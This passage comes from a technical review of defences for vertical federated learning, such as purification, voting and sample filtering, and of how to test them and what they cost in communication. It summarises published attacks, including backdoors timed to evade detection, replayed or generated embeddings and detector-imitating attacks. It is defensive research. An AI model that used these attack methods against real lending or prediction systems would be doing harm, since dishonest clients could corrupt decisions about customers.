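The condition fails whenever some legitimate variation appears in only one client's features. Suppose two applicants look the same to the bank and the retailer, but one has made three insurance claims and the other none. Then v is zero except in the insurer's block. If the insurer sends the second applicant's embedding in place of the first's, the combined embedding is exactly what honest clients would have sent for the second applicant, so the server has no error to detect.

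If q clients may be dishonest, the variation has to show in at least 2q + 1 clients, which means three clients when one may be dishonest and five when two may be. With fewer, the q clients with the largest blocks always account for at least half of the total. For the bank, the retailer and the insurer, every difference between customers would have to be visible to all three if one of them may be dishonest.

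This is awkward because the bank invited the other two clients for information it doesn't have. Purification protects information that the clients share, but not information that only one of them has. The situation is somewhat better if the server knows that certain clients are honest because, as *CoPur* points out, the proof needs the inequality only for the clients that are actually dishonest. The bank runs the server and can trust its own embedding, so variation that only the bank sees does no harm.

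Larger embeddings also give a client more influence over the result. Suppose normal embeddings have the form (a, a, 5a) because the insurer's numbers are five times as large. The bank and the retailer send 1, and the insurer sends −15 instead of 5. Keeping a = 1 leaves a residual of 20 in the insurer's block. With a = −3, the residuals are 4, 4 and 0, a total of 8, so the server chooses (−3, −3, −15) and replaces the two honest embeddings with false ones. A dishonest client could produce large embeddings on purpose, but the server can prevent this simple version of the attack by rescaling every client's recorded embeddings to the same spread before it learns the pattern.

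The guarantee can hold only if the pattern doesn't have too many dimensions. If each client sends d numbers, any M − 2q clients together send (M − 2q)d. If the pattern has more dimensions than that, it contains some nonzero v that is zero for all of those clients. This v is nonzero for at most 2q clients, so the condition fails. For example, with four clients sending 32 numbers each and one possible attacker, the pattern can have at most 64 dimensions out of 128. Exceeding this limit rules out exact recovery in the linear case, but staying within it doesn't prove that the condition holds.

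With only two clients, g must be 2, so the theorem allows no dishonest client. Its guarantee therefore does not apply to one of the two settings in which Liu, Xie and colleagues tested *RVFR*, where one of the two clients was malicious.

### CoPur: missing embeddings and approximate patterns

*CoPur*, the successor to *RVFR*, defends only against attacks at prediction time, so its second stage is simpler. The server trains an ordinary autoencoder to minimise ‖H − dec(enc(H))‖_F, with no separate matrix for errors (*Supplemental Material*). On poisoned data, this autoencoder could learn the poison as part of the normal pattern. A server that distrusts its clients during training should therefore keep the second stage of *RVFR*, but it could still use *CoPur* for predictions.

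*CoPur* improves purification in two ways. First, it copes with clients that send nothing. Let Ω be the set of clients whose embeddings arrived. The server compares blocks only for those clients and fills in the rest from the pattern. Secondly, it no longer requires clean embeddings to fit the pattern exactly. The server solves

minimise Σ_{i in Ω} ‖h_i − l_i‖ over l,

subject to Σ_i ‖[dec(enc(l)) − l]_i‖ ≤ δ,

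where δ is the reconstruction error it tolerates. It then feeds dec(enc(l)) to the joint model. If nobody has tampered with h and its reconstruction error is within δ, the best solution is l = h, so purification adds no error of its own. Embeddings still pass through the autoencoder.

The guarantee becomes approximate too. Suppose at most q of the clients in Ω are dishonest. Suppose also that whenever two decoder outputs are more than Δ apart, every set of q clients in Ω accounts for less of that distance than the other clients in Ω do, by a margin of more than 2δ. Then the purified embedding is at most Δ away from the one the server would have computed without an attack. Every layer of the decoder may be nonlinear, including the last.

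*CoPur* turns this into a guarantee about predictions using randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many randomly disturbed inputs. If the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a distance Δ, the attack cannot change the prediction. The guarantee does not mean the prediction is correct. *CoPur* reports accuracies for the unsmoothed model, because smoothing usually changed them by less than one percentage point. The guarantee does not cover these accuracies, which were measured against particular attacks.

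It is also hard to calculate how many dishonest clients a given system can tolerate. According to its *Supplemental Material*, *CoPur* can do this only in extreme cases, such as when all clients send identical embeddings and the limit approaches half of them. The dimension count suggests that the exact guarantee can fail in practice. For its experiment on NUS-WIDE, the set of tagged photographs, *CoPur* used four clients with embeddings of 60 numbers each and a code of 150 numbers. With one attacker, exact recovery from every attack requires the pattern to have at most (4 − 2) × 60 = 120 dimensions, so it is impossible if the autoencoder really uses all 150. The approximate guarantee may still hold, since it ignores small differences.

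Purification is slow as well. For each prediction, the server runs up to 100 steps of gradient descent to find a starting point and then about ten more to refine it. Testing took a few seconds per sample on the authors' machine. That is probably too slow for a shop that recommends products while a customer browses, though a bank can wait that long for a loan decision.

*RIP*, a related method for detecting anomalous participants, raises the further objection that malicious influences close to the normal pattern may remain after purification. The server removes only what does not fit the pattern, so a small or well-chosen change can survive. The theorem rules out large changes of this kind only where the clients have enough in common.

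### Graph data

In some applications the samples are connected. For example, a lending platform may know which customers have sent money to each other and use a graph neural network, which computes a customer's embedding from the features of that customer and their neighbours. Yang, Fan and colleagues argue in *A Robust Detection and Correction Framework for GNN-based Vertical Federated Learning* that the autoencoder in *CoPur* assumes that samples' embeddings don't depend on each other. The embeddings of connected samples do depend on each other, which makes the normal pattern harder to learn.

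The objection is plausible for learning the pattern. A client that invents one connection may change the embeddings of several customers, which would raise the fraction of corrupted columns. The objection is weaker against purification, since the recovery theorem concerns one embedding at a time and doesn't assume independence. Yang, Fan and colleagues did not include *CoPur* in their experiments, so they have not shown how much the dependence weakens the defense.

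Their alternative, RDC-GVFL, first identifies the malicious client and then replaces its embeddings. After training, the server asks all clients for embeddings of a labelled validation set. It tests whether the joint model classifies each sample correctly with different subsets of clients. From these results it calculates each client's Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory of how much the client contributes on average when it joins a subset. The server treats the client with the lowest total over the validation set as malicious.

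For each later prediction, the server compares the other clients' embeddings with those it stored during training to find the most similar training sample. It then replaces the suspected client's new embedding with that client's stored embedding for the matching sample. Because the labels show which client is at fault, the method can work with only two clients, a case the recovery theorem does not cover. But it loses any information about the new sample that only the suspected client had.

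Yang, Fan and colleagues tested the method on three graph datasets. On Cora, a network of research papers, with two clients, an attacker that reversed and enlarged its embeddings reduced accuracy from 80.1% to 20.5%. RDC-GVFL restored it to 70.8%. Discarding the malicious embeddings without replacing them gave 53.0%, which was lower than the accuracy under a milder attack with no defense (67.8%). The server identified the malicious client at least 78% of the time in every setting, and every time in most settings.

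However, the method makes strong assumptions. Training must be free of attacks, exactly one client must be malicious, and that client must misbehave on the validation set. A client that guesses when the server is checking can behave well until the check is over. The server also always flags a client as malicious, which lowers accuracy when all clients are honest. On Cora with two honest clients, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 70.9%.

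### Voting and filtering without separate pretraining

Other defences leave the joint training of extractors unchanged and look for suspicious embeddings. *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains an autoencoder on the embeddings from the last epoch of training, hiding some clients' embeddings so that it learns to predict one client's embedding from another's. At prediction time, the autoencoder predicts each client's embedding from every other client's. Each prediction that is too far from the embedding received counts as a vote against that embedding. The server discards an embedding if the votes against it exceed half the number of clients, then reconstructs the full set from the rest.

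Across the experiments, this method cut the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. It works only if fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and it depends on redundancy in much the same way as purification does. In one respect it needs more redundancy, because each vote uses information from only one other client.

*SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui et al., 2026) compares samples with each other instead of comparing clients. Its setting, which the paper calls split learning, is vertical federated learning with the labels on the server. In each training round, the server does the following.

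1. It combines the clients' embeddings for each sample, normally by placing them end to end.
2. It compresses the combined embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. It expands them again with a polynomial kernel, a nonlinear transformation meant to enlarge small differences between clean and poisoned samples.
4. It takes the median of every coordinate as the centre and finds the smallest radius R that includes at least half of the samples.
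5. It enlarges the radius to (1 + 1/(a + σ))R, where σ is the variance of the transformed embeddings and a is a constant, set to 1.5. It keeps the samples inside this radius for training and drops the others.

A small variance suggests little poison, so the server enlarges the radius more. Keeping only the nearest half would lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, by three to six percentage points.

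Dou and colleagues tested five backdoor attacks, including one they designed to evade their own filter. That attack searches for the strongest trigger that stays inside the radius. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, first with one malicious client out of four and then with three out of eight.

| Attack | No defence, 1 of 4 | VFLIP, 1 of 4 | SecureSplit, 1 of 4 | No defence, 3 of 8 | VFLIP, 3 of 8 | SecureSplit, 3 of 8 |
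|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 76% | 17% | 6% | 97% | 23% | 4% |
| Fu | 72% | 9% | 5% | 92% | 21% | 7% |
| BadVFL | 47% | 13% | 4% | 87% | 24% | 6% |
| He | 72% | 9% | 7% | 99% | 29% | 5% |
| Adaptive | 79% | 15% | 8% | 97% | 39% | 14% |

With one malicious client, *SecureSplit* had a clean accuracy of 83% to 87%, compared with 73% to 76% for *VFLIP*. Attacks on *SecureSplit* succeeded less than 10% of the time on all four image datasets. This low rate is mostly due to transforming the embeddings. When Dou and colleagues skipped that step and kept the half of the samples nearest to the median, attacks succeeded in 45% to 67% of cases.

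Unlike purification, which needs most clients to be clean, the filter needs most samples to be clean, so the clients don't have to hold the same information about a customer. The attacks in the main experiments poisoned 1% of the embeddings, and the filter still worked on CIFAR-10 when 10% were poisoned. But no theorem establishes when the filter will work, and Dou and colleagues did not compare it with *RVFR* or *CoPur*.

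The image datasets are also easier for the filter than a bank's data would be. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class. If only 3% of a bank's borrowers default, the defaulters' embeddings may lie far from the median, and the server could discard the customers it most needs to learn from. Counting how many samples the filter removes from each class would reveal the problem.

Filtering samples helps only during training. The server can discard a few suspicious training samples, but it still has to make a prediction for a loan applicant whose embedding from the insurer looks wrong. The filter also doesn't isolate the honest clients' extractors from poisoned samples that pass it. A server that has pretrained each client separately could filter the recorded matrix H once before training the joint model, then use purification for later predictions. Nobody seems to have tested this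 combination.

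## Testing the defence against attacks

Liu, Xie and colleagues tested their four stages together in 2021 on one dataset and against one backdoor attack. Other researchers have since published attacks that poison the server's joint model, begin after training ends, or evade an anomaly detector. Pretraining cannot stop most of these, so a useful test must separate the damage that pretraining should prevent from damage caused in other ways.

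### The RVFR experiment

The experiment used NUS-WIDE, the set of tagged photographs, with 634 image features and 1,000 text features for each photograph. With two clients, one held the image features and the other held the text features. With four, two clients held 225 and 409 image features, and the other two held 500 text features each. The attacker was always the last client, which held text features. It used the gradient-replacement backdoor of Liu, Yi and Chen to make the model output "buildings" whenever the last text feature equalled 1.

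Liu, Xie and colleagues compared their method with no defence and with two defences that alter the returned gradients. One adds random noise from a Laplace distribution. The other, gradient sparsification, sends only part of each gradient.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, 2 clients | Attack success rate, 2 clients | Clean accuracy, 4 clients | Attack success rate, 4 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 99.3% | 86.4% | 49.3% |
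| Laplacian noise | 82.4% | 35.3% | 85.3% | 31.7% |
| Gradient sparsification | 84.4% | 23.5% | 86.2% | 12.7% |
| RVFR | 86.2% | 9.5% | 83.5% | 3.6% |

The attack succeeded least often against *RVFR* in both versions. With two clients, the defence lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. With four, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points, more than either alternative, so the choice is less obvious. The attack success rate was 9.1 points lower than with sparsification, but clean accuracy was also 2.7 points lower. The published results include no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences in accuracy may be noise.

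The recovery theorem doesn't cover the two-client version, so nothing Liu, Xie and colleagues proved rules out another attack doing much better than 9.5% there.

Liu, Xie and colleagues don't report an ablation, which would remove one stage at a time to show how much each contributes. The benefit of the pretraining stage alone is therefore unmeasured. The experiments in *CoPur* (2022) don't measure it either, because they concern only purification.

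Even an ablation might have shown little with this attack, because a backdoor attacker falsifies few samples and so probably does little harm to the other clients' extractors, even in joint training. An untargeted attack, which the threat model excludes, would be a fairer test of pretraining. Clean accuracy and attack success rate also measure the complete system, so a worse result on either could come from a damaged extractor or a damaged joint model.

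### Backdoors planted during training

*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that, like the one in the *RVFR* experiment, starts with one known sample of the class it wants the model to output. It uses the returned gradients to identify other samples of that class. It then adds a trigger to its embeddings of some of these samples (1% of all the embeddings it sends), and the server's model learns to associate the trigger with the class.

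One of their datasets, Give-Me-Some-Credit, is close to the bank's problem. With two clients, the attack succeeded every time, and accuracy on clean data was 78.4% with the attack and 78.9% without it. With six clients, the attack succeeded 66% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs, the success rate was 98.7% with two clients, 98.6% with four, 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with 16.

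This backdoor sits in the server's layers. During pretraining those layers are a temporary head, so the backdoor disappears when the server discards the head. However, the attacker can put the same trigger into the embeddings that the server records at the end of the session, and the joint model will learn from them. By then, the attacker has had a whole session to infer labels. A test should therefore let the attacker falsify the recorded embeddings as well as the ones it sends during training.

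Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023), in *BadVFL*, show that the effect of an attack depends heavily on when it starts. Their attacker needs a few labelled samples from outside the training data (40 images for CIFAR-10). It behaves honestly at first, uses these samples to infer the labels of its training data, and only then starts to alter that data. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with two clients, 100 rounds of training and 10% of the samples in the target class altered. Without an attack, accuracy was 81%.

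| Round in which poisoning starts | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 30 | 73% | 79% |
| 60 | 85% | 77% |
| 80 | 61% | 80% |
| 90 | 37% | 81% |

The attack is weaker if it starts too early, when the attacker has inferred the labels badly, or too late, when too little time remains to teach the server the backdoor. Testing only an attacker that poisons from round 10 would have revealed less than half of the danger. The attacker can also accept a weaker attack to make it harder to detect. When it altered only 1% of the samples, the success rate was still 61% and clean accuracy stayed at 81%.

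Pretraining would change this timing. An attacker could spend the entire session inferring labels and start poisoning only when the server records the embeddings. The server trains the joint model on those embeddings from start to finish, so the attacker would no longer have to choose between inferring good labels and having enough time to poison the model.

### Swapping embeddings to ruin accuracy

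Untargeted attacks on vertical systems have received less attention than backdoors. At the 2026 AAAI conference, Tasneem presented one that swaps the embeddings of dissimilar groups of samples. With one dishonest client out of two, accuracy was 42.3% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 45.7% on FashionMNIST (clothing pictures), and 65.6% on UCI-HAR (tabular measurements of human activity). Limiting the size of gradients made no difference.

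The three-page paper doesn't give the accuracy without an attack, so the exact damage is unknown. For comparison, Bai and colleagues' two-client MNIST model had 95.8% accuracy, although their network may have been different. A second set of results on MNIST shows that the choice of what to swap matters a great deal.

| What the attacker swaps | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Random samples | 88.7% |
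| Randomly chosen groups | 71.7% |
| Groups in rotation | 76.0% |
| The groups most unlike each other | 46.0% |

The last figure differs from the 42.3% in the main results, and Tasneem doesn't explain why. Either way, a tester who simulated a dishonest client by randomly shuffling its data would conclude that the system was fairly robust. The attack also gets stronger when the attacker knows more labels, with accuracy falling from 78.2% when it knew 0.5% of them to 31.1% when it knew 10%.

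The later stages of *RVFR* should struggle to correct this attack. MNIST has ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so replacing the embeddings of one digit corrupts about a tenth of the columns in the matrix H. The guarantee for learning the normal pattern allows at most 6.9% of columns to be corrupted, and less if the pattern has more than one dimension. Pretraining should still work, so the attack is a good way to distinguish the contributions of the stages.

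### Attacks that begin after training

*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a client can control the predictions of a finished model. In a replay attack, the client saves its embedding of a sample that the model confidently assigned to the desired class, then sends it in place of another sample's embedding. In a generation attack, the client builds a stronger embedding by making small changes and observing their effect on the prediction. The retailer in the bank's system could use either attack to get an unsuitable applicant approved.

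Both attacks use the class probabilities that the server returns with its predictions. If the server withholds these probabilities, the client can approximate them with its own model, which requires the correct labels for about 1% of the training samples. The client may have followed the procedure throughout training.

The attacks' success depends mainly on the attacker's share of the features. On three two-class datasets, covering company bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews, the generation attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time once the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it needed more than half. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because half a picture of a digit is an incomplete feature, whereas a column of a table is complete in itself. The bank's data are tables, so the less reassuring results, from the two-class datasets, apply to them.

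A little poisoning during training makes the attacks stronger. In one variant, the attacker adds the same random pattern to its embeddings of 1% of the samples in the target class. This makes the server's model more sensitive to the attacker's embeddings, though it usually isn't enough to create a working backdoor. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker held half of the features, the poisoning raised the success rate of the generation attack from nearly 60% to over 90% and that of the replay attack from 30% to 47%. On a two-class task, an attacker with only 10% of the features reached a success rate of almost 90%.

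Just rescaling each client's embedding removed much of the danger from clients with few features. On the bankruptcy data, it cut the success rate of an attacker with 10% of the features from over 99% to 30%. On MNIST, with 30% of the features, the rate fell from 85% to zero. The attacks still worked when the attacker held more than half of the features. A server should rescale the embeddings before purifying them anyway, so comparing purification with no defence might make an improvement from rescaling look like an effect of purification.

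### The number of clients and the choice of victims

Bai and colleagues found that their attack became much weaker as the number of clients grew. Qiu and colleagues found no such weakening, and in some cases the attack became stronger. The two experiments divided the features differently. Bai and colleagues divided them equally, so the attacker's share fell from a half with two clients to a sixteenth with 16. Qiu and colleagues kept the attacker's share at 10% and split the rest among a growing number of honest clients, so no single honest client dominated the prediction any longer.

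This casts doubt on one reading of the *RVFR* results. Without a defence, the attack success rate fell from 99.3% with two clients to 49.3% with four. Liu, Xie and colleagues connect the drop with the additional honest clients, but the attacker's share of the features also fell, from 61% to 31%, which may well explain most of the drop. A bank with four partners, one of which supplies most of the data, should expect a success rate closer to the two-client figure.

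Which clients are dishonest also matters. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers an outsider who can intercept and alter the messages of a few clients and can switch clients over time. The outsider treats the choice of clients as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each possible set is like a slot machine with an unknown payout. The outsider tries various sets, records how often the attack succeeds with each, and increasingly favours those that might be the best. There are 21 possible sets when two of seven clients are attacked, and 3,276 when three of 28 are.

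Across six datasets, this attacker forced the output it wanted in 38% to 99% of cases. The attack worked considerably better with the best set of victims than with others, and the attacker found that set without prior knowledge of the model or the data. But it needed the returned class probabilities and up to 2,000 queries for each sample. Few lenders would accept the same loan application 2,000 times, so limiting repeated queries would be an easy precaution.

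Yao and colleagues also tried a defence related to purification, in which the server passes all embeddings through an autoencoder before making a prediction. On FashionMNIST, this reduced the success of untargeted attacks by 35% to 72%, more than the other two defences they tried. Unlike purification, the autoencoder does not try to identify the clients at fault, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well purification would work.

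### Attackers who expect a detector

*VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with much less knowledge. The attacker trains honestly, has no labelled samples and never sees class probabilities. It receives only the predicted label, or a rejection if the server's anomaly detector flags the embeddings.

The attacker first sends honest embeddings for a small, varied selection of samples, about 1,000 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. It uses the returned labels to build imitations of the server's model and the detector. It then alters its remaining samples so that the imitation model gives the desired output and the imitation detector does not flag them.

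With an autoencoder as the detector, the attack succeeded in 39% to 96% of cases across eight combinations of model and dataset. Tan and colleagues also ran Qiu and colleagues' attack against the same detector, and it failed every time in all eight combinations. A server's owner who tested only that older attack would have declared the system safe. The new attacker doesn't need to know which kind of detector it faces. In one test on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 88.8% of the time when it imitated the wrong kind and 88.3% when it imitated the right one.

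These experiments used two clients and a detector that rejects suspicious embeddings instead of repairing them. But purification also relies on a learned pattern, so it may have the same weakness.

The 96% comes from a set of film reviews in which half belong to the target class, and the model gave the attacker's desired output for 45% of them without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the rate without an attack was about 9%, so a success rate of around 90% there indicates a far more effective attack than 96% does on the reviews.

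### Setting up a test

A bank can't run these attacks on the live system, and it has no access to its partners' raw data. It also can't rely on a clean set of test samples because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, a dishonest client helps to prepare any such set and can poison it. The practical solution is to simulate all clients on the bank's own machines, using a dataset it holds in full. The bank should divide the features in proportions that resemble the real partnership, because the attacker's share matters so much. The simulation also lets the bank examine the honest clients' extractors, which it could not do in the real system.

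The bank needs four versions of the system. It trains the extractors either jointly or one client at a time, and in each case gives the joint model either the original or the purified embeddings. All four versions should rescale the embeddings in the same way, so that the bank doesn't confuse the effect of rescaling with that of purification.

Each version has to run under every attack and also without one, because pretraining may reduce accuracy by itself. In an invented example, joint training gives 90% accuracy without an attack and 60% with one, while separate pretraining gives 87% and 80%. Pretraining then lowers accuracy by three points when everyone is honest, but reduces the loss from the attack from 30 points to seven. Results under attack alone would show the 20-point gain but not the three-point loss.

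The attackers should differ in when they act and what they know.

- One attacker should be malicious from the first batch and aim to ruin accuracy, for instance by swapping embeddings as Tasneem does. It should do so both during pretraining and when the server records the embeddings. This attacker has the best chance of harming the honest clients' extractors in joint training, so it gives pretraining the most to prevent.

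- Another should behave perfectly during pretraining and falsify only the recorded embeddings. In the versions with joint training, the tester should try several starting times, since Naseri and colleagues found that the success rate more than doubled between the worst time and the best.

- A client that stays honest until the model is in use should try replayed embeddings as well as the more careful approach of Tan and colleagues. Pretraining should make little difference to either. If it seems to make a large one, the likely reason is that the joint model relies on the attacker's features to a different degree after separate training.

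- Several clients should collude. With four clients and two attackers there are only six possible pairs, so the tester can try them all. Liu, Xie and colleagues always made the last client the attacker, and the results of Yao and colleagues suggest that such a fixed choice can miss the worst case. It is worth adding one more attacker than the recovery theorem allows, to see whether the defence weakens gradually or collapses.

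- Finally, an attacker should know the defence. The tester gives it copies of the server's autoencoder and joint model and lets it search for embeddings that still produce the desired output after purification. Real clients would rarely know this much, so the result is a pessimistic estimate.

Dou and colleagues' adaptive attack shows the value of the last test. With three of eight clients malicious, it outperformed the four existing attacks, even against *VFLIP*, which it was not designed to evade.

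### Making the numbers comparable

Results for the same attack can vary widely between laboratories. Bai and colleagues report a success rate of 98.6% for their attack on CIFAR-10 with four clients and no defence. Dou and colleagues measured 76% for the same attack, also on CIFAR-10 with four clients, using one attacker. The networks or settings presumably differed. A bank should therefore compare a defence only with an undefended system it has trained itself, not with a published figure.

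Results also vary between repeated runs of the same experiment. Bai and colleagues ran theirs five times, and on one image dataset with 16 clients, the success rate averaged 36.9% with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. A single run could easily have given 25% or 50%, a bigger difference than many defences make. Five runs with different random seeds are a reasonable minimum, and the tester should use the same seeds for all four versions of the system.

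The choice of classes can have an even larger effect. With 30% of the features of CIFAR-10, the generation attack of Qiu and colleagues caused horses to be classified as deer in 87% of cases and as cars in 0.01%. A tester who tested only cars would think the attack harmless. The bank has only two classes, but making a likely defaulter look safe may be much easier or harder than the reverse, and only the first will earn an attacker money. For each direction, the tester should also record how often the model gives the attacker's desired output without an attack.

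### Recognising a failure of isolation

Pretraining allows an unusually strict test, because an honest client's extractor should be exactly the same whatever the other clients do. The tester fixes the starting weights, batches and random seeds, then runs pretraining twice with honest clients only. The two sets of weights should match exactly. If they don't, the software isn't reproducible, often because a graphics processor adds numbers in an order that varies between runs, and the tester has to fix this before testing attacks.

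The tester then makes one client malicious, repeats the run, and compares the honest clients' weights again. The attacker should send enormous numbers, prolong its session, and do anything else that might disturb a quantity the sessions share, without trying to hide. Even a difference in the last digit means that one session has affected another, though a tiny difference may do no practical harm.

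The comparison needs to be checked by running the same attack in joint training, where it should change the honest clients' weights. If the weights match there too, either the attack isn't running or the program is comparing a file with itself.

The circumstances in which the weights differ help to locate the fault.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Honest weights differ only when the attacker trains first | The server carries over a head, an optimiser's averages, normalisation statistics or a stream of random numbers |
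| Honest weights differ only when sessions run in parallel | The sessions share a limit on gradient size or another quantity that the server updates continuously |
| Honest weights differ whatever the order | The attacker influences the labels, the choice of training samples or the settings |
| Honest weights match, but clean accuracy falls | Isolation works, but the joint model has learned from false embeddings |
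| Honest weights match and clean accuracy holds, but a backdoor works | Isolation works, but the later stages have missed the attacker's poisoned embeddings |

The attack success rate, whether high or low, is no evidence of whether isolation works. If isolation leaks, purification could still repair the damage from the attacks that the tester happened to try, which would keep the success rate low and hide the leak.

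If runs can't be reproduced exactly, the tester can measure the quality of the extractors instead. After each run, the tester trains a small new classifier on only the honest clients' embeddings, with correct labels. If an attack lowers this classifier's accuracy by more than the normal variation between seeds, it has probably damaged the extractors. This test is less sensitive than comparing weights and will miss small leaks.

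The same measurement in joint training shows how much a dishonest client harms the other clients' extractors when nothing isolates them, a figure missing from the *RVFR* experiment. This is the most harm that pretraining could prevent. If even the most destructive attacker does little damage to those extractors, the bank can train jointly and focus on protecting the joint model.

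## What the pretraining costs in communication

Pretraining adds a stage to training, but the whole procedure can need less communication than joint training if the extractors stay frozen afterwards. This matters because recent surveys still count the size and number of messages among the main practical limits of vertical federated learning, according to *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (2026).

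### Counting the bytes

In each epoch, a client sends one embedding per customer and receives a gradient of the same length. With n customers, d numbers per embedding, b bytes per number and E epochs, one client's traffic is

T = 2 × E × n × d × b.

The factor of 2 accounts for data travelling in both directions. Suppose the bank and the retailer have 60,000 customers in common, and each of the retailer's embeddings contains 128 four-byte numbers. The retailer then sends 60,000 × 128 × 4 bytes, or 30.72 MB, per epoch and receives the same amount back, for a total of 61.44 MB.

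| Plan | Calculation | Traffic per client |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs of joint training | 100 × 61.44 MB | 6.14 GB |
| 50 epochs of pretraining, then 100 joint epochs | 150 × 61.44 MB | 9.22 GB |
| 50 epochs of pretraining, then freezing and one upload | 50 × 61.44 MB + 30.72 MB | 3.10 GB |

Compared with joint training alone, pretraining raises traffic by half if joint training follows and roughly halves it if the extractors are frozen instead. Joint training after pretraining also lets clients affect each other's extractors again. Liu, Xie and colleagues freeze the extractors, since their server disconnects from the clients once it has recorded the embeddings.

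The 50 epochs are an assumption. If pretraining took 100 epochs, the frozen plan would need 6.17 GB, about the same as joint training. The second plan might need fewer joint epochs, because its extractors are already partly trained when joint training starts. With 20 joint epochs, it would need 4.30 GB.

All these figures are proportional to the number of customers and the length of the embeddings. With 32 numbers per embedding, as in the *RVFR* experiments, they fall to a quarter. With six million customers, 100 epochs of joint training would take 614 GB per client. An 8-byte customer identifier adds less than 1% to the 1,024 bytes that a client and the server exchange per customer in each epoch.

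### Waiting time and server computation

The number of messages can matter more than their size. With 64 customers per batch, an epoch takes 938 exchanges, and 50 epochs take 46,900. If the network adds 50 milliseconds to each exchange, the delays total 39 minutes, whereas transferring 3.10 GB at 100 megabits per second takes only about four minutes. Batches of 1,024 would cut the delays to two and a half minutes, though the server might have to adjust the learning rate.

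Each step of joint training also lasts until the slowest client finishes. Suppose two clients alternate between one and three seconds per batch, and one is always slow when the other is fast. Each joint step then takes three seconds, but each client alone would average two. Pretraining the clients separately, in parallel, avoids this delay.

A client still has to wait for the server in both cases. When Amalanshu and colleagues timed joint training, a client spent 2.18 seconds per epoch waiting for gradients and 1.83 seconds on its own calculations, not counting network delays. A small temporary head should shorten the wait, because the server has less to compute.

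The heads need very little computation or memory on the server. A linear head that turns 128 numbers into scores for two classes has 258 weights, and the recorded embeddings of three clients take up 92 MB. Purification could take far longer, because *RVFR* purifies the entire training set. At three seconds per customer, roughly the speed of *CoPur*, purifying 60,000 customers one at a time would take 50 hours. But the server can process many customers at once, and *RVFR*'s simpler procedure may be faster.

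### Admitting a client later

Suppose a telephone company joins the bank, the retailer and the insurer after a year. If the existing extractors are frozen, only the newcomer has to train, which takes 3.10 GB of communication in the example. Training all four clients jointly from the start would take 24.6 GB. The server adds the new embeddings to its matrix for the customers that all four parties share, then relearns the normal pattern and retrains the joint model without contacting the other clients.

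Removing a client requires less communication for the same reason. The server deletes that client's part of the matrix and retrains its own models, while the remaining clients keep their extractors.

### Training extractors without any feedback

Most of the traffic in the frozen plan comes from repeatedly exchanging embeddings and gradients. Clients can avoid these exchanges by training their extractors without the server. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, describes clients that train this way before joint training to reduce communication, at the risk of a bias towards their local data.

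Decoupled vertical federated learning is an autoencoder method by Amalanshu and colleagues. In it, one or more servers without labels, called aggregators, combine the clients' embeddings.

1. Each client trains its autoencoder on its own records and keeps the encoder as its feature extractor.
2. In scheduled epochs, the client also sends its embeddings to every aggregator. If a message doesn't arrive, the aggregator uses the last one it received from that client.
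3. Each aggregator joins the clients' embeddings end to end and trains a second autoencoder to compress them. It can store the joined embeddings and continue training while clients are offline.
4. When this training ends, the clients run their extractors on the labelled customers they have in common. The aggregators compress the results and send them to the party with the labels.
5. That party trains a classifier on the compressed embeddings.

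Amalanshu and colleagues designed the method to survive crashes. In their main test, they cut MNIST digits into four strips, one for each of four clients, and used four aggregators. In separate runs, they made connections, clients or aggregators fail with probability 0.3 each time the system used them. A failed component recovered with probability 1, 0.5 or 0.1 at each later attempt. With a recovery probability of 0.1, a component would be out of service about three quarters of the time. The table shows accuracy at this recovery probability. For joint training, the last column refers to failures of the central server.

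| Method | No failures | Connections fail | Clients fail | Aggregators fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled training | 97.80% | 97.72% | 97.58% | 97.60% |
| Joint training, zeros for missing embeddings | 97.84% | 97.44% | 96.95% | 97.31% |
| Joint training, old embeddings reused | 97.85% | 93.45% | 91.78% | 97.69% |
| Joint training, incomplete batches skipped | 97.86% | 77.21% | 80.22% | 97.29% |

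Decoupled training clearly beats skipping batches, but replacing missing embeddings with zeros comes within 0.7 points of decoupled training. FedOnce, an earlier method in which clients train alone and upload once, reached 97.50% when clients failed, and its difference from decoupled training is well within the variation between runs. The simulated failures stopped before the last stage, so the results don't cover crashes while the classifier is training or making predictions.

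Without failures, decoupled training was less accurate than joint training on three of four other datasets and equal on the fourth. On credit card defaults, the dataset closest to the bank's problem, its accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 84.1% for joint training. Decoupled training was more accurate than joint training when few records had labels, because clients could also learn from records that the other parties lacked. Its accuracy was 76.5% with 128 labelled MNIST digits and 88.9% with 1,024, compared with 65.1% and 87.3% for joint training.

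The clients can also choose how often to send embeddings. Each client in the MNIST experiment sent 80 numbers per digit to each of the four aggregators. Sending them in all 20 epochs took 1.54 GB per client and gave 97.30% accuracy, while sending them once took 0.077 GB and gave 96.84%. Clients also spend less time waiting, although training a decoder raises computation time to 2.79 seconds per epoch, from 1.83 in joint training.

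A dishonest client cannot damage another client's extractor, but it can still send false embeddings to the aggregators, which pass the error on to the classifier. Amalanshu and colleagues tested only crashes and left corrupted messages to future work.

### Using public encoders

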